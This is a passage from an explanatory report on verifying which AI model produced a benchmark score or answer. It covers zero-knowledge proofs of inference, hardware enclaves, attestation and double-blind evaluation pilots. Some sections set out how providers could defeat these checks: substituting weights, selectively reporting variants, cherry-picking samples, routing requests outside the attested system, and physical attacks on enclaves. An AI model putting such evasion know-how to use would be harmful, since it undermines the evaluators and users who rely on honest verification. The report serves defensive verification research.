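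For the last step, South and colleagues suggest serving answers immediately and proving them later, on request. The developer only has to save a small record with each answer. A challenge establishes which model produced that one answer, and random challenges give the same kind of statistical assurance as the spot checks described earlier. However, the developer has to disclose its model's general architecture, because the circuit reveals it.

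### The models proved in 2024

South and colleagues tried the pipeline on small models of many kinds. The times are for one output.

| Model | Weights | Proving time | Verification time | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 0.7 MB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 276 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of text model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
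| Image decoder | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a miniature language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

Proving a single token from nanoGPT took 46 minutes. At that rate, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with one token per answer, would have taken one machine 32 days, although several machines could have shared the work. South and colleagues found that memory was the tighter limit, because the machine has to hold the proving key.

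Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of weights. The image decoder has four times as many weights as nanoGPT, but nanoGPT took 20 times as long to prove. South and colleagues describe proving time as roughly proportional to the number of constraints, the individual equations in the circuit, but nanoGPT had less than five times as many constraints as the decoder. Their software pads each circuit to a power of two, which explains only part of the difference. A linear forecast for larger models would therefore have underestimated their proving time.

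### Language models since then

One response to the memory problem is to prove a model in pieces. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits a transformer, the design behind most language models, into layers and proves each one separately. Each proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output. The verifier uses these to check that each layer's output matches the next layer's input, so the prover cannot switch to different numbers between layers. For a 12-layer model, the proofs come to about 83 kilobytes, and separate machines can produce them at the same time.

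Functions such as exponentials can't be written simply as additions and multiplications, so NanoZK looks up their values in tables with 65,536 entries. In tests, this changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001.

The proofs measured in NanoZK are for models much smaller than any useful language model. On a processor with 64 GB of memory, Wang proved complete layers with up to 128 numbers per token and the attention part alone with up to 256. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, uses 768. Wang projects that proving GPT-2 Small would take about 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, assuming the GPU speeds up the main operation 15 to 30 times.

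Wang ranks the layers by how strongly they affect the output, so that auditors who cannot check every layer can choose the most influential ones. Checking the top-ranked half covered 62 to 86% of the total sensitivity in three models. But a provider that knew the ranking could alter the lowest-ranked layers, and Wang says full soundness requires checking all of them.

Earlier systems had already proved larger models. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the 2024 system zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove an inference by Llama 2 7B. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, targeted models the size of GPT-2, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives zkGPT's proving time for GPT-2 as about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed another system, DeepProve, on 16-token texts. When the text grew from 4 to 32 tokens, proving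 took only about 1.8 times as long, so figures from very short texts overstate the proving time per token.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built with researchers from several universities and companies. The largest model in the paper's experiments is Llama 4 Maverick, whose leaderboard score caused the confusion of April 2025. FlashProve works on a third party's 4-bit version of Maverick. It saves time by proving only the weights that each token uses. It also proves finished requests in batches and loads the weights piece by piece, so it needs only one GPU and about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

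Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports speeds of 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests and 17 for a single request. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites two comparisons from Anthropic's technical report. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code.

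Solberg's system, Sable, proves complete answers from models with about 30 billion weights, including the random choice of tokens and where the answer ends. Sable gains speed by calculating with 31-bit numbers, but circuit arithmetic wraps around at a fixed prime, like the hours on a clock. If the prime were 7, the product 3 × 5 would count as 1, and a dishonest prover could pass off 1 as the correct result. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and some of the model's sums can reach 2³⁰, so Sable must also prove that no value went past the limit.

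| System | Model | What it proved | Proving time | Verification time | Proving hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One inference | 388 s | 2.4 s | GPU | Measured |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One inference | 22 s | No figure | 32-thread processor | Measured |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s | Not included | 32 processor threads | Measured |
| NanoZK | Attention part of one layer, width 256 | One pass | 184 s | 3.4 s | One processor | Measured |
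| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221 to 226 s | 17 s per request | One H100 and 24 processor cores | Measured |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | One RTX PRO 6000 | Measured |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small, 124 million weights | All 12 layers in turn | About 14 min | No figure | GPU | Projected |

Sable's proofs each reveal some values from the computation, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs from the same commitment would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, but anyone with the right GPU can rerun an open model's benchmark for about a fiftieth of the cost of proving the result. A proof makes more sense when many people want to check the result and few of them own such a GPU.

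FlashProve hides the weights. Its commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. That is plenty for evaluations but not enough for a popular service. A new commitment would presumably have a different value, so the provider would also have to show that the old and new ones contain the same weights.

### What it costs to prove a benchmark run

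In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model. If proving is 1,000 times slower, a 10-minute benchmark run takes about 7 days to prove on the same hardware. At 10,000 times slower, it takes nearly 70 days. According to a talk summarized in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), this gap had been closing over the previous two years.

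Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve uses 72 times as much GPU time as the vLLM engine, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. At those rates, the 10-minute run would take 12 to 16 hours to prove. With Sable's overhead of 41 to 50 times, it would take 7 or 8 hours.

The two overheads have different baselines. Solberg compares Sable with Sable's own inference engine, and a faster engine would make the overhead higher. FlashProve's baseline is vLLM processing input text, which is faster than generating text, so the overhead should be lower for a benchmark with long answers.

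A developer could easily afford to prove the results of a 500-question test with either FlashProve or Sable. If each question and its answer fill FlashProve's maximum of 1,024 tokens, one H100 would prove the whole test in about 77 minutes at 111 tokens per second. The proofs would take up 9.4 GB, and a verifier with a 24-thread processor would need about two and a half hours to check them. With Sable and 4,096 tokens per question, proving would take about 13 hours and cost $32 at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per request.

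Sequence length is now a bigger obstacle than price. A model that reasons at length or works as an agent soon exceeds 1,024 tokens. Sable has proved a sequence of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, but attention accounts for about half of the work at that length, and the work it requires grows with the square of the number of tokens. Neither system has demonstrated proofs for long agent tasks.

### The circuit and the model that users get

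FlashProve and Sable both prove statements about an integer version of the model, while commercial services normally run a floating-point version. Integer sums come out the same in any order, which removes the rounding differences that complicate exact replay. But the integer version differs slightly from the floating-point one and sometimes produces different tokens.

On WikiText-2, a standard collection of encyclopedia text, FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit model about the most probable next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of passages and 9.4% in another. The figure for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B was 13.7%. If each position independently has a 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token answer has less than one chance in 1,000 of matching throughout. Consistent with this, Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none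 of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An auditor who treated any mismatch as proof of substitution would therefore wrongly accuse honest providers.

Converting a model to integer arithmetic changes its scores less than the exact wording of its outputs. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. A proven score is therefore a reasonable guide to the floating-point model's score, unless the decision depends on a point or two. FlashProve has no such comparison on task benchmarks, so it is not yet known how close a score proved with it would be to the original model's.

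Sable's solution is to give customers the integer model itself. The proof then applies exactly to what they receive, but the model may be a little worse. For Qwen2.5-32B, perplexity rose by 8.3%.

FlashProve offers a looser rule for replies from the ordinary model. It accepts them if the integer model assigns their tokens a high enough probability, within limits set by the user. Ticong points out that passing this test does not establish how the text was generated. A closely related model could write text that falls within the same limits, and there are no published tests of how often this would happen. By default, FlashProve checks only the single most probable token after a given text, which is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with one letter.

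Song's spot-check design avoids the integer stand-in, but has so far proved complete answers only for very small models.

The software that checks a proof can also have faults. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to prove that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. A slow verifier written in Lean accepts only statements that the soundness proof covers. Most people would use the fast C++ verifier, which has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The prover has not been formally checked. An error in it should not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that the time taken to produce a proof might also leak information about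 them.

### Questions that a valid proof leaves open

A developer could train a model on the test questions and then produce a valid proof of its score. The proof would correctly show that the committed weights produced that score, but the score would be worthless as a measure of ability. South and colleagues concede that an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". The same limit applies when a benchmark is badly chosen or its answer key is wrong.

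If a developer commits to its weights before anyone writes the test questions, it cannot have trained those weights on them. An evaluator could also keep the questions secret and publish only their hash, so that several developers can prove scores on the same test. South and colleagues warn that a score on a private test means little by itself, because readers do not know what it measured. Someone readers trust would have to vouch for the questions.

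Zero-knowledge proofs do not by themselves prevent selective reporting. A developer could produce valid proofs of the scores of many private variants, like those Meta tested before the Llama 4 release, and publish only the best. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to register one commitment before the test and accept results only for that one.

Random sampling gives a developer another way to pick favorable results. If a model answers each question correctly 60% of the time, a developer who runs every question three times and proves only the best answer can raise the score to about 94% (1 − 0.4³). Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the client supplies. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, so an evaluator would have to require that the model always output the most probable token.

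The circuit only maps input tokens to output tokens, so it also leaves out parts of the served configuration. A system prompt is part of the input, but a verifier can compare it with the one used in the evaluation only if the provider reveals it or commits to it. Filters that replace the answer afterwards and routers that send some customers to another model run outside the circuit. Solberg notes that if a provider cuts a FlashProve reply short, the remaining text passes as a shorter reply. A safety score proved for the bare model may therefore be higher or lower than the one users would measure.

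As with the spot-check designs, a verifier needs to know that the commitment is the one the evaluators recorded. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights if the model is open, but if it is closed, someone other than the service under examination has to vouch for the commitment.

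## Binding a score to a model with trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software loaded in the enclave. A developer can therefore run a benchmark inside an enclave and publish a signed record that ties the score to particular weights and a particular test, without revealing the weights.

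An enclave can run the ordinary floating-point model at close to its normal speed, which zero-knowledge proofs cannot yet do. But the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has physically tampered with the machine.

### From start-up to a signed report

Older enclaves such as Intel's SGX protect a single program. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so AI software can run in them almost unchanged. An outsider checks an enclave by remote attestation, which usually works like this:

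1. Measured start-up: as the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. This hash is the enclave's measurement. The machine's owner can load any software but cannot choose the measurement.
2. Challenge: the verifier sends a new random number, so that the provider cannot reply with an old report.
3. Signed report: the hardware signs the measurement, the random number and any data that the enclave's software adds. The signing key is supposed never to leave the hardware.
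4. Comparison: the verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with a known value.
5. Encrypted channel: the enclave's software has created a pair of encryption keys and put the public one in the report. The verifier encrypts data with it, and only the enclave can decrypt them.

A GPU needs its own check. Nvidia says its H100 chip also measures its start-up, then opens a secure session with the enclave on the main processor. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the GPU's signed report shows it is a genuine Nvidia chip running in protected mode. Intel's attestation service checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says the developer should release secrets, such as the key that decrypts its weights, only when everything matches.

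### The weights need their own hash

The start-up measurement usually covers the operating system and the serving software but not the weights, which are much larger and often loaded later. An attestation of the software alone would be the same whether the enclave held the evaluated model or a cheaper one.

The signed report covers the model's weights only if the attested software hashes them and includes the hash in the report. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights, including those of a small add-on to the base model, once at start-up and uses that hash in every later attestation. It then binds the model, the system prompt and the inputs to each output. This gives the verifier more assurance than a hash the provider merely publishes, because the verifier has checked the software that computes it, and altering that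 software to report a false hash would change its measurement.

An attestation can cover other parts of the served configuration that run inside the enclave, such as a filter, but not a router on another server that decides which requests reach the enclave. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a Linux feature that logs the hash of each file the software opens after start-up and protects the log with a register that accepts only additions. Every patch to the measured software changes the measurement, so a verifier who checks each session would notice a silent update, but would also need a new value to compare against after every harmless patch.

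Enclaves could also help with agents that use the web, because attested software can fetch a page itself, so nobody has to trust the evaluator's recording. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shows only which site the data came from, not whether they are correct.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test secret so that the developer cannot prepare for it. Both encrypt their files for an enclave whose attestation they have checked. The procedure has three stages:

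1. Prepare: if the model is too large for the audit enclave, an enclave quantizes it and hashes both versions. It publishes an attestation that the smaller model came from the larger one.
2. Audit: the developer uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test code and dataset. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code from interfering with the measurements. It releases one overall score and an attestation that links this score to the hashes of the model and the test.
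3. Serve: a new enclave includes the earlier attestations in its own. The developer loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash does not match the one in those attestations. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

The attestations from the prepare and audit stages go into a public log. To check whether the audited model wrote an answer, a user verifies the hardware signature on that answer's attestation, confirms that the attestation contains the right prompt and answer, and looks up the model's hash in the log. The user can also keep the attestation and show it to a regulator later if the answer is harmful in a way the audit failed to anticipate.

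The published pseudocode for the audit stage signs the hashes of the model and the test but omits the score, so an implementer would have to add the score to match the paper's description. More importantly, the design lets a developer audit the quantized model and serve the full one. The prepare attestation proves how the two models are related, but they may still get different scores.

### What the prototype cost

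Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits, on a CPU in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, XSum for summarizing, and ToxicChat for responses to toxic messages and jailbreaks. For comparison, they ran the same quantized model without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

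| Setup | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Per token, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary 4-core processor ($2.61) with the GPU ($0.12), so it leaves out the enclave. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

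Most of this gap comes from the lack of a GPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor. It cost twice as much mainly because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a larger machine, part of which was reserved for the host system.

The three MMLU scores for the quantized model differ by no more than chance would explain with 500 questions. The comparison with the 16-bit model is less clear because the table gives 58.9% for the GPU, but the text also mentions 54.6%, perhaps because one figure excludes answers the grading software could not read. Depending on which figures are comparable, the 16-bit model scored between 1.5 and 7.5 points higher. A user of the 16-bit model would therefore want an audit of that model, or at least a measurement of how much quantization changes the score.

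### Enclaves with GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but noted that they could not yet combine several GPUs. Newer hardware has improved on both points.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combined an Intel TDX enclave with an H100 GPU in *PAL*M*. They evaluated Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller models on MMLU and a German–English translation test. Their attestation contains hashes of the model, tokenizer, test data and score, together with the GPU's report. They report an overhead below 11% for common operations compared with the same enclave without these measurements, so the figure excludes the overhead of the enclave itself.

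Large datasets need more care. If a dataset stays on an ordinary disk, the machine's owner could change a record after the enclave has hashed it. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record *d*ᵢ when the enclave reads it, together with its position *i*, and multiply the results:

*H* = Πᵢ *h*(*d*ᵢ, *i*)

The multiplication takes place in a finite number system, so *H* stays the same size however many records there are. An enclave can read the whole dataset in random order and still get the same *H*, because the order of multiplication does not matter. Changing a record or swapping two records in the dataset gives a different *H*. In one experiment, computing these hashes lengthened a pass over a collection of books from 332 to 577 minutes. When the collection fitted into the enclave's memory, hashing it once took three seconds. Most test sets are small enough for the faster method.

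*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports how much the enclave itself slows workloads on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran each workload with protection on and off on the same machine, disks and GPUs. The last column shows the loss in tokens per second for serving and the extra time for training.

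| Workload | Model | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, patched software | Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | Usually about 1% or less, at worst 6.5% |
| Serving, standard software | Qwen3 8B | 1 | 34 to 39% |
| Serving, answers of 2,048 tokens | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 4 | 1.5% |
| Serving, answers of 2,048 tokens | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| Serving, answers of 256 tokens | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 14.4% |
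| Training at 16 bits | In-house model, 41 billion weights | 8 | 13% |
| Training at 8 bits | The same model | 8 | 24% |

The GPUs did their arithmetic at almost full speed, and the delays came from encrypted communication. Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. The standard vLLM engine sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation with Qwen3.5 9B, so the expected delay is 185 × 12 ≈ 2,200 microseconds per step. Asad and Grunseid measured a delay of 2,280 microseconds on a step that otherwise took 4,510. Software can remove most of this delay by bundling the commands.

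The loss of 34 to 39% had a related cause. The standard software had to wait for each new token to travel back to the processor, and a patch that moved this transfer into the background almost eliminated the loss. Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up, because every byte has to be encrypted.

Processing a prompt on several GPUs creates a lot of this traffic, so benchmarks with short answers may slow down more than ordinary chat. Even with a 14.4% loss of speed, a 10-minute benchmark run would take less than 12 minutes.

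NVIDIA's tests on a newer version of Blackwell gave similar results. With Qwen3.5 397B, protection reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%, so the company's headline figure of up to 98% of normal performance applies to the better cases. Both sets of measurements come from companies with an interest in the technology.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or start-up time. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' dataset experiments, producing the attestation took about a second. That delay hardly matters for a benchmark, but it would slow down a service that needed a new hardware report for every answer. The service could instead attest a signing key once, at start-up, and sign its answers with that key.

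Blackwell enclaves can combine up to eight GPUs in one machine. The protected mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow a model that needs several machines. A third generation of GPU enclaves comes with the Rubin architecture, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

### Proprietary software and secret weights

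A verifier can compute the expected measurement independently if the software is open source and always compiles to the same file. If the software is proprietary, the verifier has to get that value from the developer, and a match shows that the enclave is running the program the developer measured, but not what the program does.

Imamura, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, proposed a remedy in October 2026. Two enclaves examine the secret source code *S* and issue certificates:

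- The build certificate contains the hash of *S* and the measurement *m*_B of the program compiled from it.
- The audit certificate contains the hash of *S* and the results of automated checks, such as a security scan.

When the verifier later attests the running program, the hardware reports a measurement *m*. The verifier accepts the program if *m* = *m*_B and both certificates contain the same hash of *S* and of the build settings. The running program therefore came from code with those audit results, although the verifier has seen neither the code nor the program. The software that does the building and auditing must be open to inspection, because otherwise the verifier would only be trusting a different secret program.

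A simpler version of this process works for a model's weights and needs no build certificate. An audit enclave runs a benchmark and certifies the score together with a hash of the weights it tested. Later, an open-source server in another enclave hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the hash in its attestation. If the two hashes match, the score belongs to the model being served. This resembles the audit and serve stages of Attestable Audits, but a developer could reuse the certificate on other kinds of hardware that can report a trustworthy hash.

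Imamura's prototype tested only a small part of the proposal. It used an SGX enclave to check a Python script for syntax errors and security problems, and produced a certificate of the results. It did not evaluate a language model or verify a complete chain from audit to service. The experiments by Schnabl and Chantasantitam and their colleagues are better evidence that enclaves can attest model evaluations.

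As with zero-knowledge proofs, a developer could show only the favourable results, so Imamura recommends that verifiers specify in advance which audits they require. A certificate stops being valid if the chip maker discovers a security flaw and revokes the platform version it was issued on. The developer then has to repeat the audit on a repaired platform, even if the model and the test have not changed.

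### Trust in the chip maker and the code

The chip maker has to protect the signing keys and build the isolation correctly, and outsiders can check little of this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's GPU enclaves, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Amazon both supplies the technology for Nitro Enclaves and operates the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. Repeating the audit makes a false score harder to pass off but increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one platform could expose the weights and the test.

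The attested code can also be faulty. If a bug makes a server hash one weights file but run another, its attestation will still pass. Publishing the code helps only if somebody examines it closely enough to find such errors. Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to confirm that their protocol is secure under their assumptions, which exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

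Some systems also have a weakness in how they tie the encrypted channel to the attested machine. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported research showing that a client could verify a genuine enclave and still send its data to a different machine. The researchers tested seven ways of linking the attestation to the connection, and none fully prevented this. A standards group is working on the problem. Signing each answer inside the enclave, as in Attestable Audits, should help users detect answers from another machine, but it would not protect the prompts they already sent.

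### When the provider owns the machine

Researchers have used physical attacks to break some Intel and AMD enclaves and Nvidia GPU attestation that relies on them, according to SecurityWeek and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remain outside what its enclaves are meant to resist. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning mitigations.

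These replies make some sense for the usual customer, who rents a machine in a guarded data centre and mainly wants protection from the cloud company's software and other tenants. They are much less reassuring when a verifier checks a provider that owns its machines, because the party with a reason to cheat also has physical access. If such a provider obtained a signing key, it could forge an attestation for a model it had never run. Schnabl and colleagues' statement that memory encryption keeps physical attackers out is therefore too strong for enclaves in general.

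An attestation from a provider's own machine still helps guard against mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version or mixing up audit results. It also makes deliberate substitution harder, since changing a model's name or editing a web page is no longer enough. But a regulator who suspects a provider of serious fraud would need some assurance about who has physical access to the hardware.

Imamura recommends running audits on machines owned by a neutral third party, such as a cloud company with tightly controlled data centres. The verifier then needs to know that the enclave is in such a data centre, but ordinary attestations do not include its location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a signed statement from a separate security chip that identifies the machine as part of a cloud company's platform. This approach assumes that nobody compromised the machine before it arrived at the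 data centre. The cloud company must also be neutral, which is doubtful when it sells access to the model being audited.

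## Pilots and services that use trusted hardware

In the enclave experiments described so far, researchers ran models that anyone can download. In two pilots since 2024, separate organisations supplied the model and the test. They showed that a developer and an evaluator can agree to run a private test on a private model, but neither pilot linked the tested weights to a model that the public uses.

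### The 2024 pilot with stand-ins

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, software that lets outsiders run approved code on data they cannot see. In 2024 it worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to find out whether two organisations could agree on a joint evaluation inside an enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that neither side risked real secrets. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

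One organisation kept its model on its own server and the other kept its data on another, each with a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions, then submitted it with rules on how the enclave could use the real model and data and who would receive the result. Staff at both organisations read and approved the code, and could check the enclave's attestation themselves. The two servers then sent the model and data through encrypted channels to the enclave, which ran on an AMD processor and an H100 GPU in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

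Writing and approving the computation, running it and delivering the result took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. People spent nearly 27 minutes of that agreeing on what to run, and the transfer, the computation and the return of the result took the other 1 minute and 11 seconds. The total apparently leaves out earlier work to set up servers and open firewalls. The test used a tiny model and five rows of data, so its short computing time is a poor guide to how a real benchmark would perform.

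Trask and colleagues focused mainly on the approval process, and they list several problems to solve before anyone could use it for a commercial model. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide for its own models. Large models also need many GPUs, and the timing of messages between the GPUs could leak information. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for a simple indicator like the padlock icon in a web browser.

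The attestation covered the firmware, the virtual machine and the application. The published account describes no hash of the weights, so the institute had to rely on Anthropic's statement of which model was in the enclave. This hardly mattered in this pilot, which used a stand-in model, but the next pilot used a commercial one.

### The Gemini pilot of 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the questions. Google still knew when someone was testing its model.

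The model in the pilot was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest in its family. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the pilot took place in July and August 2026, and the model had been generally available since July 2025. Google described it as "frontier class", which is somewhat overstated for a small model that was already a year old.

Two evaluators tested it. The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that started work in January 2026. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. AVERI drew its prompts from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological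 weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore in particular.

If an evaluator sends private prompts through an ordinary API, the developer can read them. The prompts may later end up in training data, even by accident, which would make the next model's score less meaningful. If the prompts stay secret, the evaluator can reuse them on a later version and compare the two scores. This makes the evaluation easier to repeat, but only for someone who has the prompts.

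Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed measurement of its software and checks it.
3. The parties exchange made-up versions of the model or test if they need them to write compatible code.
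4. Each party uploads its code and private assets. It may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
5. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the code once both have approved, and sends the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

The developer's blacked-out code could copy the evaluator's prompts and send them out. To guard against this, OpenMined's tool syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions on an approved list. A function that adds two arrays of numbers, for example, cannot send anything over a network. If every blacked-out step uses functions like this, the code cannot send anything either, so the evaluator can approve it without reading it.

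The enclave was a virtual machine on Google's cloud, with an Intel TDX processor and a single H100. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. MINT Research says AVERI took no payment for the work, though AVERI's policy allows it to accept API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

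Nobody published a safety score. Trask and colleagues do not state how many prompts the evaluators used or how long the runs took, and they give the version of AILuminate as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. Their figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead comes from Nvidia's earlier tests of the H100, not from the pilot. They report that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than the hardware did, which fits the 2024 timings, but they give no hours or costs that another evaluator could use to plan an audit. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and most of the others work for the other participants, so there is no outside account of how the pilot went.

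### What AVERI had to take on trust

The approved-list check did not cover all of Google's code. Running Gemini with only open-source library functions would have taken too much engineering work for the project, so some proprietary functions remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. The Gemini server communicated with other software through local connections inside the machine, which may have limited how it could send data out, but AVERI could not confirm from the code alone that the prompts were safe.

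The operating system had a similar gap. In the full design, outsiders can rebuild every layer of software except the lowest ones, which the chip maker supplies, and one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substituted version. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of its enclave operating system, and outsiders have validated the build process. But nobody outside Google can reproduce a build exactly, because each one takes a private signing key as an input.

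Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking an enclave's guarantees would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude. The cloud provider is usually a third party with little reason to collude, but here it was the company that the prompts were supposed to be hidden from. The physical attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves described earlier did not require the chip maker's help.

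The statement by Isaac and colleagues that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong. Google would have had to subvert its own system to see them, and that obstacle is probably enough to prevent accidental leaks into logs or training data. But a government testing for dangerous cyber capabilities, one of the uses Google suggests, might want stronger protection. The evaluators could have used another company's cloud, as the 2024 pilot did, but Google would then have had to load Gemini's weights onto a competitor's machines.

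### Were the tested weights the public ones?

Neither pilot proved that the tested weights were the ones used in a public service. This was not a goal of the 2024 pilot, which used GPT-2 only as a stand-in. The 2026 pilot kept the weights and prompts secret, apart from the gaps described above, but relied on Google's word for which weights were tested.

According to the technical report, the hardware measures the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the start-up system, the container software and the application. The report does not list the weights, which Google streamed into the enclave during initialization, and nothing in it suggests that the enclave hashed them. Based on this description, the signed measurement would have been the same if Google had loaded the public version of Flash-Lite, an earlier checkpoint or a variant trained to refuse more often.

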